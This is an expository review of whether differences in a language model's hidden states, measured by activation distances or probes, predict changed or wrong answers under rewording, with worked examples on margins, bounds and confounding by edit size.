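# Do differences in a language model's internal states predict its output errors? Evidence from probes and activation distances

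## What is being asked and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that answers a prompt, such as a question, by computing which words are likely to come next. It can give different answers to two prompts that ask the same thing. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, give an example from a medical test set. A woman who is 28 weeks pregnant has fever and joint pain, her doctors test for Lyme disease, and the model must choose from a list of options. Llama3-8B, an open-weight model (anyone can download its internals), chose different options when the researchers changed only the order of the list. A sibling model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, chose tetracycline whatever the order, which is wrong because tetracycline, unlike amoxicillin, has known risks in pregnancy.

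A language model computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, as it processes a prompt and produces an answer. Researchers can record these in open-weight models, and many have asked whether they can be used to predict problems in the output. If two equivalent prompts produce very different hidden states, is the model more likely to answer them differently? Is it more likely to be wrong? The Lyme question suggests that a model can be wrong without being inconsistent. Comparing two option orders could expose Llama3-8B's instability, but it would not expose the error of Llama3-8B-Instruct, which gave the same wrong answer throughout.

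### What a model computes before it answers

A model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every token position, using only the vectors at that position and earlier ones. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state, or activation, and in current models it usually contains thousands of numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

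Researchers mostly work with the natural logarithm of that probability, the log-probability. It is 0 for certainty, −0.69 for one half and −4.6 for one in a hundred. A small difference in log-probability can decide the answer. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model that correctly preferred "They slow down" to "They speed up". When the options were reworded, "Their speed decreases" scored −8.2 and "Their speed increases" scored −8.1, so the model preferred the wrong option, which it rated about 10% more probable.

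An output difference between two prompts can therefore mean a changed answer or a changed probability. A tiny shift in probability can change the answer, as it did here, and a large one can leave it the same. Prompt sensitivity is the degree to which a model's output depends on wording when the correct answer does not. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) measures it as the difference in the log-probability the model assigns to the same next token, normally the correct one, after two prompts with the same meaning.

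Measuring activation distance requires a similar choice, between Euclidean and cosine distance. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors, and it ignores their lengths. For example, if a = (3, 4) and b = (6, 8), then b points the same way as a but is twice as long, so its Euclidean distance from a is 5 and its cosine distance is 0. If c = (4, 3), its Euclidean distance from a is √2, about 1.41, and its cosine distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. So c is closer to a by Euclidean distance, but b is closer by cosine distance. If every vector is first scaled to length one, the two measures always rank pairs in the same order, because the Euclidean distance is then √(2 − 2 cos θ), where θ is the angle between the vectors.

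Researchers usually read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. It is the only prompt position whose state can draw on the whole prompt, and the model uses it to predict the first token of its answer. The last position is also easier to compare across rewordings, because they often have different numbers of tokens and their earlier positions don't line up. The choice of layer varies more. Ganesh and colleagues use the final layer for one of their scores, while Liu and Chu track the distance through all layers.

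Researchers can also train a probe instead of measuring a distance. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from hidden states. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds the results to get a score. To build a probe for wrong answers, researchers fit the weights on questions whose answers they have graded, then test the probe on questions they held back.

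The usual measure for such scores is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose wrong answers are the positive cases, and two of them score 0.9 and 0.4 while two right answers score 0.6 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in three of the four wrong–right pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

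An AUROC means little unless the predicted outcome is stated. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.823 for a medical model that reads images and text, but this is for predicting whether an answer will change under rewording, not whether it is wrong. The predictor is entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible answers and can be computed without access to hidden states. Entropy is therefore output-side information, as are the prompt, the answer text, the token probabilities and repeated samples. A method that needs hidden states should outperform methods that use only output-side information.

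### Three claims that are easy to run together

Two prompts are paired inputs if they ask for the same answer but differ in wording, language or an irrelevant detail. One claim is that the activation distance between paired inputs predicts an output difference. A second claim, which sounds stronger, is that this distance predicts an error, meaning an answer that is wrong by some external standard. A third is that the hidden state from a single prompt predicts an error, typically through a probe.

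Testing either claim about errors requires an answer key, but testing whether activation distance goes with changed answers does not. A link between distance and changed answers may arise only because a bigger change to the input can increase both (an input-similarity artefact). Correlations of this kind also don't establish that the hidden states cause the answers to change. To test that, researchers copy a hidden state from one run of the model into another and check whether the output changes, a technique called activation patching.

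Simple arithmetic shows why predicting disagreement is not the same as predicting error. Take 100 questions, each in two wordings, with these made-up results:

| | Second wording right | Second wording wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First wording right** | 70 | 8 |
| **First wording wrong** | 8 | 14 |

The model makes 22 errors on the first wording. A distance that predicted disagreement perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0, would flag the 16 questions on which the answers to the two wordings disagree. Only 8 of those are errors on the first wording, so the distance would miss 14 of the 22 errors, and half of the questions it flagged would be false positives. Its AUROC for predicting first-wording errors would be about 0.63 (counting ties as half).

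Flagging is somewhat useful, because the model answers a flagged question wrongly half the time and an unflagged one only 14 times in 84. But to do much better, the distance would have to separate the 14 questions the model gets wrong both times from the 70 it gets right both times. Success at predicting disagreement is no reason to expect that it can.

A model can also change its answers often when questions are reworded and still be right most of the time. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* reports that its medical model, before extra training made it more consistent, changed its answer under rewording on 74% of predictions but was right on 78.7%. If both figures describe the same questions, at most 21.3% of answers were both changeable and wrong, so even if a detector flagged every changeable answer and no others, at least seven in ten of the answers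 it flagged would be correct.

### How often rewording changes the answer

The most careful measurements come from *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH-500). GPT-4.1-mini reworded the questions. The researchers discarded near-copies, then used a language model and a separate entailment classifier to remove rewordings that had changed the meaning. Human annotators agreed with the filter on 92–98% of pairs. The models always produced their most probable token, so random sampling could not explain a change in their answers.

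One of their measures is the chance that two randomly drawn wordings of a question get different labels, which is close to the 16 in 100 of the made-up example. In percent, for a selection of the models:

| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19 | 16 | 16 | 13 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 17 | 13 | 9 | 5 |
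| Llama-3 8B | 16 | 18 | 17 | 11 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 5 | 21 | 23 | 13 |

These rates are slightly underestimated because the formula can draw the same wording twice. On the factual sets, answers are labelled correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a switch from a wrong answer to a refusal counts as a change. Qwen-3 0.6B has the lowest rate on SimpleQA, where it got none of the questions right in their original wording and declined about nine in ten. On the mathematics sets, the table counts only switches between right and wrong. Including switches from one wrong number to another raises the GSM8K figure for Qwen-3 0.6B from 23% to 42%.

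Average accuracy hides most of this. In Faghih and colleagues' results, it typically changed by 0 to 5 points under rewording. Qwen-3 1.7B's answers to the original TruthfulQA questions were exactly as accurate as its most common answers across rewordings. The two sets of answers had different labels on 23% of questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out. The same happened on a smaller scale in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, where rewording the answer options of an English science test turned 102 wrong answers right and 149 right answers wrong, for a net loss of 1.9 points.

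Other studies report higher rates, partly because they tested more than two variants of each question, which gave models more chances to change their answers. A rate of changed answers is therefore hard to interpret without the number of variants. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models six wordings of each question from six multiple-choice benchmarks. On average, 15–30% of questions drew more than one answer. The researchers had not yet checked their machine-written rewordings by hand, so some changes of answer may reflect changes of meaning. Ganesh and colleagues tried up to 20 orderings of the answer options per question on Med-HALT, the medical test set with the Lyme question. Llama2-13B-Chat changed its choice at least once on about 60% of questions.

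Newer and larger models may be less sensitive to rewording, at least on some tasks. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on clinical decisions that depend on a patient's values. It compared each reworded case with repeated runs of the identical prompt, which is the right baseline because a model that samples its words at random canVary its answer without any rewording. Heavier rewording barely raised the rate of changed decisions (a rank correlation of 0.046), while reversing the patient's stated preference raised it sharply. Because these decisions concern values rather than facts, the result is evidence about differences in output but not about errors.

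### Errors that survive rewording

Real models also keep getting some questions wrong across different versions of a prompt, like the 14 in the example. Ganesh and colleagues identify these errors using self-consistency, the probability that two randomly chosen versions of a prompt lead to the same choice. They call an answer prompt-agnostic if its self-consistency is at least 0.8, and prompt-sensitive otherwise. A wrong prompt-agnostic answer is a persistent error. For instance, Llama3-8B-Instruct keeps naming Rosa Parks as the first person in the civil rights movement to refuse to give up a bus seat to a white passenger, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. The popular version of the story is probably far more common in the training text.

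How many errors persist depends heavily on the questions. In the same study most errors on TruthfulQA, which its designers built around common misconceptions, were persistent. On Med-HALT many more depended on the prompt. Faghih and colleagues' data allow a rough count for GPT-4.1. Among the questions it failed in the original wording, at least one rewording brought a correct answer for 20.4% on SimpleQA, 44.8% on TruthfulQA and 48.3% on GSM8K. No rewording rescued the rest, which is between about half and four fifths of the failures. (On the two factual sets, failures include questions the model declined.)

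Consistency alone is therefore a poor sign of correctness, and among weak models, the more consistent ones can even be less accurate. Lunardi and colleagues found that consistency and accuracy had a correlation of −0.51 among models of up to 15 billion parameters and +0.79 among larger models. The negative correlation may partly reflect weak models that pick the same option number every time. This would explain why four of the weakest models have the same accuracy as one another, to two decimals, on each of the six benchmarks, always between 22% and 27% with four options to choose from.

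Using a larger model may not solve this problem. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied errors that recur when a model answers the same prompt several times with random sampling, rather than when the prompt is reworded. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, errors that varied between samples became much rarer with size, while repeated errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. If errors that persist under rewording follow the same pattern, disagreement between answers will miss a growing share of the remaining errors as models get larger. Probes on hidden states also did much worse on the repeated errors.

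Ganesh and colleagues tested whether common warning scores follow correctness or consistency. For each of 16 models, they compared the average of each of four scores on right and wrong answers, then did the same for consistent (prompt-agnostic) and inconsistent (prompt-sensitive) answers. They conclude that the scores detect consistency and not correctness, which is somewhat stronger than their results support. Across three datasets, 11 of the 12 comparisons on consistency were significant at the 0.05 level, but so were 6 of the 12 on correctness. One of the four scores uses hidden states. It is the cosine similarity between the state after the question alone and the state after the question plus the chosen answer. This score separated consistent from inconsistent answers on all three datasets, but right from wrong answers only on Med-HALT. Each test had only 16 pairs of averages, so the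 lack of a significant difference between right and wrong answers on the other two datasets is weak evidence that no difference exists.

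## What a distance between hidden states can imply about outputs

A model computes its output from its hidden states, so the two must be linked somehow. How much we can infer about the output from a distance between hidden states depends on the layer, the direction in which the states differ, and how close the model was to giving another answer.

### The guaranteed link at the last layer

After the last layer, the model compares the hidden state at the final position with a fixed vector for every token in its vocabulary. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, write this step as

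p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

Here x is the prompt, f(x) is the final hidden state, g(y) is the fixed vector for token y, and the sum runs over all tokens y′. The dot product f(x) · g(y), which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, is the logit of token y. The rest of the formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

The prompt enters this formula only through the final state f(x), so two prompts can get different next-token probabilities only if their final states differ. A study that finds a non-zero last-layer distance whenever the answer changes has therefore confirmed only a consequence of the model's architecture.

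Nearly every pair of prompts has a non-zero distance between its hidden states, so only the size of the distance can be informative. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) restates a proof that, in a model with randomly drawn weights, any two distinct prompts have distinct final states with probability one, and extends it to the output probabilities. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) looked for the closest pairs that occur in practice and found texts that differed only by line breaks added at the end. In two such pairs, the last-layer Euclidean distances were 1.274 and 1.146, which are small for these models but well above zero.

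Two final states can be far apart and still produce identical outputs, because any part of f(x) that is perpendicular to all the differences between token vectors adds the same amount to every logit and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Many current models also rescale the state to a standard length just before computing the logits, so doubling every entry of the unscaled state moves it a long way in Euclidean distance but has practically no effect on the output.

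At earlier layers, even the one-way guarantee fails for a single position, because the remaining layers also use the hidden states at other positions. For example, two prompts of equal length that end in the same token have identical last-position vectors before the first layer, yet the model may answer them differently. The remaining layers can also shrink or amplify differences between states. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether distances at earlier layers correlate with output differences at all, or how strong the correlation is at any layer.

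### From a distance to a bound

Liu and Chu try to describe how strongly the distance between hidden states is related to a change in outputs. Let F(h) be the log-probability the model assigns to the correct token when the hidden state at some layer is h. Let h₀ and h₁ be the states for two wordings of a question, and let Δh = h₁ − h₀.

The derivation starts from the gradient, ∇F(h₀), a vector that lists how fast F changes as each entry of the state changes, starting from h₀. If those rates stayed constant all the way to h₁, the total change would be each rate times the change in its entry, added up:

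F(h₁) − F(h₀) ≈ ∇F(h₀) · Δh

This is a first-order Taylor expansion. For small distances, its approximation error shrinks with the square of the distance, so halving the distance cuts the error to about a quarter.

A dot product equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle φ between them, so the right-hand side is ‖∇F(h₀)‖ × ‖Δh‖ × cos φ, where ‖ ‖ denotes length. A cosine always lies between −1 and 1. Dropping it can only make the expression larger in size, which is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and it gives Liu and Chu's bound:

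|F(h₁) − F(h₀)| ≤ ‖∇F(h₀)‖ × ‖Δh‖ (approximately)

The last factor is the Euclidean distance between the activations. If the gradient has length 0.05 and the distance is 10, the log-probability can change by at most about 0.5, so the probability can rise or fall by a factor of at most about 1.65.

If the bound is small, the outputs can differ only slightly. They may also differ only slightly when the bound is large, because the derivation leaves out the cosine, which may be close to zero. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so the bound would overstate the change about fiftyfold if Δh pointed in a random direction. Real differences between prompts are not random directions, so the true factor has to be measured.

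This matters for how Liu and Chu explain prompt sensitivity. They argue that language models push rewordings apart from layer to layer, that this makes the bound large, and that the model therefore struggles to keep the two log-probabilities equal. But a large bound only removes a guarantee that the outputs will be similar. Something else has to make them differ. (Their experiments, which later sections take up, are better evidence for the claim than the bound is.)

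Liu and Chu also drop the higher-order terms because the two prompts are close in meaning, but the expansion is only reliably accurate when the hidden states are close, and they measure distances of up to about 70 in Llama3.2-3B. They acknowledge that this linear approximation may introduce errors. If those errors are large, the expression is no longer an upper bound. A true bound would use the largest gradient anywhere on the straight line between the two states, which is much harder to compute.

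The formula also treats the hidden state as one vector. At earlier layers, a full expansion would need a term for every token position whose state differs between the prompts. The two prompts that end in the same token, for example, have a last-position distance of zero before the first layer, so the bound is also zero, even though their outputs can differ.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a hidden state has only two entries and the model uses the first entry, s, to choose between answers A and B. It answers A if s is positive and B if s is negative, and it gives A the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). At the hidden state (0.5, 3), s is 0.5, so the model gives A a probability of 0.62 and answers A. The gradient of A's log-probability with respect to the hidden state points along the first axis and has length 1 − 0.62 = 0.38.

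| Move | Distance | Liu and Chu's bound | Actual change in log-probability of A | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 3) to (0.5, 13) | 10 | 3.78 | 0 | stays A |
| (0.5, 3) to (−0.1, 3) | 0.6 | 0.23 | −0.27 | A becomes B |
| (5, 3) to (−5, 3) | 10 | 0.07 | −5.00 | A becomes B |

The move to (0.5, 13) covers a distance of 10 and has no effect on the output, which doesn't depend on the second entry. The move to (−0.1, 3) covers a distance of 0.6 and flips the answer. Ranking the moves by distance, or by the bound, wrongly puts the one with no effect above the one that flips the answer.

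The last row shows how the approximation can fail. At (5, 3) the model gives A a probability of 99.3%, so the gradient of the log-probability is close to zero. The bound for a move of 10 is therefore only 0.07, but the log-probability falls by 5, about 75 times the bound, because the gradient grows along the way. Even in the middle row, where the move is short, the change slightly exceeds the bound.

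Cosine distance doesn't solve the problem. It happens to rank the first two moves correctly, at 0.008 and 0.020, but a move from (0.5, 3) to (0.5, −3) also leaves the score unchanged, and its cosine distance is 1.95, close to the maximum of 2.

### Direction and margin

The example generalises to any score s = w · h + b, where w is a fixed vector of length one and b is a fixed number. The answer changes when s crosses zero. The margin is |s|, which is also the distance from h to the boundary where s = 0. When the state moves by Δh, the score changes by w · Δh, the component of the move along w. So the answer flips exactly when this component points towards the boundary and is larger than the margin. In the example, w is (1, 0) and the margin at (0.5, 3) is 0.5. The harmless move has no component along w, while the other flips the answer because it goes 0.6 towards the boundary.

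If a hidden state moves by less than its margin, the answer can't change, whatever the direction of the move, because the part of the move along w can't be longer than the whole move. At (0.5, 3), for example, any move shorter than 0.5 leaves the answer unchanged.

A language model has a boundary for each rival token. To switch from token y to token y′ at the last layer, the logit of y′ must overtake that of y. The relevant direction is therefore g(y) − g(y′), and the margin is the gap between the two logits divided by the length of that vector. The gap equals the difference between the two tokens' log-probabilities, so it can be computed from the outputs alone. An activation distance that predicts changed answers should therefore be compared with this gap, which measures how close the model already was to switching.

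Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, work out when a rewording can flip a text classifier's answer. They measure the size of a rewording with a second model, as the distance between that model's representations of the two texts. Because text comes in discrete steps, they approximate the rewordings near a given text by a continuous space, and they treat the classifier's response as linear within it. A rewording of size at most η can then flip the answer if and only if

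η × √Σ > γ

where γ is the margin and √Σ is the farthest that a rewording of size one can move the classifier's hidden state along w. The condition separates quantities that a raw activation distance mixes together or leaves out. A large distance may come from a large rewording (η) or from a model that responds strongly to a small one. It may also lie mostly in directions other than w, in which case it contributes little to the left-hand side, and it contains no information about γ.

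They also derive a version that doesn't depend on direction. It replaces √Σ with the greatest distance that a rewording of size one can move the state in any direction. If the result is still no larger than the margin, no rewording of that size can flip the answer. They call this test conservative because failing it doesn't mean that a flip is possible. The large movement may be in a direction that doesn't affect the classifier's output.

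Unlike Liu and Chu's bound, their analysis accounts for the linear approximation's error. If r is the largest such error for rewordings of size up to η, a flip must exist when η√Σ exceeds γ + r and cannot exist when it is below γ − r. Between those values, the linear analysis doesn't determine whether a flip exists. For small rewordings, r shrinks roughly with the square of η, so this range is narrow for minor edits and may be wide for heavy paraphrases. These statements apply to the continuous approximation, which may include rewordings that no real sentence matches.

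The condition assumes a fixed w, which language models have only at the last layer. For more complicated scores, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari replace w with the gradient of the logit difference. The same replacement extends the idea to a language model's earlier layers, but the direction that matters can then differ between prompts.

### When similar outputs come from dissimilar states

The reverse question is whether similar outputs imply similar hidden states. Most of the theory on this concerns two models given the same inputs and is part of the study of identifiability, the extent to which a model's outputs determine its internal representations.

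*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reviews a theorem about two models that assign the same probabilities to every token on every input. If their final states and token vectors use every available dimension, the final states of one model are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. Such a transformation can rotate the space and stretch it by different amounts in different directions.

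Because of that freedom, two models with identical outputs can differ in which pair of prompts is farther apart. In the two-dimensional example, suppose a second model stores the second entry at a hundredth of its size but gives the same answers and probabilities. The harmless move now runs from (0.5, 0.03) to (0.5, 0.13), a distance of 0.1, while the move that flips the answer still covers 0.6. Liu and Chu's bound for the harmless move also drops, from 3.78 to 0.04, whereas the dot product ∇F(h₀) · Δh is zero in both models. Training settles on one particular scaling, and distances under that scaling may be informative, but the outputs alone don't guarantee it.

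If the outputs are only nearly equal, the final states need not be related by a linear transformation. Nielsen and colleagues prove this for the usual measure of closeness, KL divergence, which is the average difference between two models' log-probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities. They start with a model whose final states form clusters, one near each token's vector. In a second model, the clusters are in a different order, and the token vectors move with them. As the token vectors get longer, both models put nearly all their probability on the same top token, so their outputs converge while their hidden states do not change. In a simulation, lengthening the token vectors from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two sets of states are linear transformations of each other, never rose above 0.001.

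Something similar happened when they trained an image classifier twice on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The two runs had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but one placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and the other placed them between automobiles and horses. The correlation was 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the proof, because the two runs did not give nearly equal outputs (the KL divergence between them was about 1.1).

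The mismatch arises because KL divergence gives almost no weight to improbable tokens. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows that closeness in logits, which counts every token equally, does guarantee that the final states are approximately linear transformations of each other. If every token's probability is at least τ, KL divergence also limits logit distance, but the bound on the squared distance is 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million.

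Comparing two prompts in one model is different because both states are read with the same token vectors, with no unknown transformation between them. If the final states differ by Δf, the logit of each token y differs by Δf · g(y). If the token vectors vary in every direction, the full list of differences in log-probability also determines Δf, so the final states and the full set of log-probabilities carry the same information.

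The final states for two wordings of a question can still be far apart when the wordings get the same answer with almost the same confidence, because improbable tokens have so little weight. Suppose that rewording a question lowers the probability of an irrelevant token from one in a million to one in a trillion. Its log-probability falls by 13.8, which requires a real difference between the final states, but the probabilities of all the plausible answers change by only about one part in a million.

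In Nielsen and colleagues' later paper, student networks learned to copy a teacher's classifications of bird images. A linear classifier could also read attributes such as crest colour from the teacher's final states. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities using KL divergence named the birds at least as accurately as the teacher, but a linear classifier recovered the attributes from their states barely better than chance. Students trained to match the logits kept much more of this information. If language models behave the same way, a probe may predict errors well from one model's states but much less well from those of another model that gives nearly the same answers.

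These identifiability results all concern the representations just before the output. Nielsen and colleagues describe extending them to earlier layers as an open problem, so evidence about distances measured in the middle of a network has to come from experiments.

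## How input similarity can create a false link, and the controls that test for it

The simplest such experiment measures the activation distance and the output difference for many pairs of inputs, then correlates the two. A positive correlation is hard to interpret because some pairs differ in a single word and others in nearly every word, and this variation can easily produce the correlation by affecting both measurements.

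### Edit size as a common cause

The question "What is the capital of Australia?" can be reworded lightly, as "What's the capital of Australia?", or heavily, as "Name the city where Australia has its seat of government." Because the heavy rewording changes almost all the tokens, it will usually move the hidden state further, and it will probably also change the probability of "Canberra" more. Across many pairs that range from light to heavy rewordings, hidden-state distance and output difference will therefore correlate, even if the two are unrelated among pairs reworded to the same degree.

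Edit size, or how much the texts of two prompts differ, is then a common cause of both the distance between their hidden states and the difference between their outputs. The hidden states still help produce the output, but measuring their distance may give no more information than comparing the two texts, which needs no access to the model.

Edit size can create a false correlation only if it affects both the internal states and the outputs. If it affects outputs as weakly as it affected the frontier models' clinical decisions described earlier, it can create almost no false correlation. Edit size may have a stronger effect on the outputs of the small open-weight models used in most hidden-state studies, so each study needs to measure that effect.

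### Holding edit size fixed

A partial correlation estimates how strongly two quantities would correlate if a third stayed fixed. For activation distance D, output difference O and edit size E, it is

r(D, O | E) = [r(D, O) − r(D, E) × r(O, E)] / √[(1 − r(D, E)²) × (1 − r(O, E)²)]

Suppose that distance and output difference correlate at 0.5, distance and edit size at 0.7, and output difference and edit size at 0.6. If edit size were the only link between distance and output difference, the two would correlate at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The actual correlation is 0.08 higher. Dividing 0.08 by √(0.51 × 0.64) = 0.57, which accounts for the variation that remains when edit size is fixed, gives a partial correlation of 0.14. Distance accounted for 25% of the variance in output differences before the adjustment, but it accounts for only 2% of the variance that edit size leaves unexplained. A study would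 need about 200 pairs to distinguish that from zero at the usual 0.05 level.

Even the remaining correlation of 0.14 may be false. Measures of edit size are noisy, which weakens their correlations with other variables, so the formula subtracts too little. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that reflects the true quantity. If the edit-size measure had a reliability of 0.84, the true correlations with edit size would be 0.76 and 0.65 instead of 0.7 and 0.6. Their product is 0.5, which equals the original correlation, so edit size would account for all of it.

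*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with simulated data on ice-cream sales and swimming-pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. The two correlated at 0.49 over 120 observations. Adjusting for recorded temperature correctly reduced the correlation to −0.02, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. The false link remained statistically significant after this second adjustment in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

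Larger samples make this worse, because they make the leftover correlation easier to detect. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's calculations, with a reliability of 0.4 and 30,000 observations, a test meant to give false positives 5% of the time gives them 76% of the time. Studies of prompts can easily reach this size, since a program can generate thousands of rewordings. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which include measurement error explicitly. A quicker check is to report how low the reliability of the edit-size measure would have to be for the result to vanish. In the example, it would only have to fall to 0.84.

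### Removing input similarity from hidden-state similarity

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found a similar artefact when comparing pairs of networks, mostly image classifiers (*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*). They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether items that are similar in one network's hidden states are also similar in the other's. A score of 1 means the pattern is the same. In one demonstration, they fed 20 small photographs to two networks whose weights they had scrambled with random noise. The networks' first layers scored 0.99, higher than the 0.95 for a trained network and a further-trained version of it. The scrambled networks scored so high because both preserved the similarities between the photographs themselves.

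To correct for this, Cui and colleagues calculate the similarity of every pair of items twice, once from the raw inputs (k⁰) and once from the hidden states (k). They fit the equation k = αk⁰ + residual and compare the networks on the residuals alone. With this correction, the scores in the demonstration were 0.43 for the scrambled networks and 0.72 for the trained ones, which is the expected order.

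The correction also helped with text. Cui and colleagues trained copies of a multilingual language model on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian. They expected copies trained on languages more similar to English to stay closer to the original model. The rank correlation between a language's similarity to English and its copy's similarity to the original was −0.36 with ordinary CKA and 0.92 with the corrected version. The correction helped much less in predicting behaviour. The rank correlation between how much two image classifiers' hidden states differed and how much their accuracy on corrupted images differed rose from 0.139 to 0.145.

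The regression step can be applied directly to paired prompts, but with the same main weakness. Cui and colleagues saw most of the benefit in shallow layers, and suggest that in deeper layers the input's effect may no longer be simply additive. Subtracting a multiple of input similarity could then leave some of the artefact in the middle layers, where many language-model studies take their measurements.

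The scrambled networks also suggest a control, which is to run the same paired prompts through an untrained copy of the language model, with random weights, and correlate its activation distances with the trained model's output differences. The copy has learned nothing, so any correlation must come from the inputs. If the trained model's distances correlate no more strongly, they are probably just a measure of edit size. A stronger correlation would show that training contributes something, but that may only be a better general measure of sentence similarity.

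### Measuring how much the input changed

To adjust for edit size, studies need a way to measure it. One option is to average each prompt's input embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token before the first layer, and take the distance between the averages. A hidden-state distance that predicts output differences better than this input distance must reflect more than which words changed. But averaging ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have an input distance of zero even though the prompts differ.

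*Hallucination-R1* (2026) controls for input similarity by subtraction rather than statistical adjustment. It uses hidden states from the middle of Qwen2.5-3B to measure the distance between an original question and a rewording, first without the model's answers and then with them, and subtracts the first distance from the second. The result was mostly positive for rewordings that broke the model's factual consistency, and negative or near zero for the others. Subtraction fully removes the effect of the question only if each unit of question distance adds exactly one unit to the distance with answers. Different answers also make the texts that include them differ more, so a positive result is partly just a sign that the answer has changed.

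Token overlap (the share of tokens that two prompts have in common) and the difference in prompt length take even less compute. They detect the crudest artefacts, but token overlap treats replacing a word with a synonym and replacing it with an unrelated word as equally large changes. *VWEN* (2026), a study of Vietnamese paraphrasing, uses a fuller measure. It counts the edits needed to turn one sentence's syllables into the other's, does the same for their grammatical structures, converts both counts to percentiles and averages them.

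Researchers can also match pairs on edit size, for example by comparing only pairs that differ by one word. Unlike the partial correlation, matching doesn't assume a linear relationship. It still depends on how edit size is measured, because replacing "big" with "large" and replacing it with "considerable" are both one-word edits but may affect the model very differently. Matching also narrows the range of pairs, so a result for one-word edits may not hold for full paraphrases.

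An outside sentence encoder, a separate model that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, is usually a stronger control. In an Alignment Forum post, Ho used such an encoder to predict models' responses without using their hidden states. Ho asked nine models whether they would say statements such as "It's important to be kind to others", then predicted a model's response to each statement from its responses to the other statements the encoder rated most similar. The predictions correlated with the actual responses at above 0.85 in the best cases. Excluding statements with a similarity above 0.9 lowered the correlation by only about 0.02 in those cases, and by about 0.10 where it had been below 0.7. Finding similar statements with the models' own layer 0 activations worked less well.

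Ho's statements express different opinions and have no correct answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about errors. But it implies that, on any varied set of prompts, similar hidden states should go with similar outputs simply because similar prompts lead to both.

Encoders are less useful when all the pairs are close paraphrases. In *VWEN*, the encoder E5 gave genuine paraphrases similarities of 0.95 to 0.99, and its scores alone could not separate them from near-duplicates. Scores in such a narrow range make a noisy control, with the consequences that Westfall and Yarkoni describe. An encoder's vectors can also reflect properties other than meaning. *SPARTA* (2025) found that one of the 768 numbers in the vectors of SONAR, another encoder, had a correlation of −0.956 with text length.

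An activation distance may be linked to the output even if it doesn't improve on predictions made from an encoder's distance, but then it isn't needed for prediction. Even if it does improve them, the extra information may be common to language models in general. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) tests for this by using other language models as a baseline. Across eight models and 5,000 nouns, the similarities that other models shared explained much of the similarity structure in a given model's hidden states. The model's own choices in a word-association task added some information beyond that baseline and a lexical one. A study of paired prompts could likewise test whether a second model's distances predict the first model's output differences as well as the first model's own distances do.

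### Controls for probes

A probe can use information about the input more flexibly than a distance can. Models make more errors on some topics than others, so a probe could predict errors by detecting the topic from the hidden state. The basic control is a classifier trained on the same labels as the probe but using only the words of the prompt. A common version uses TF-IDF, which counts the words in each prompt and gives more weight to words that few prompts contain.

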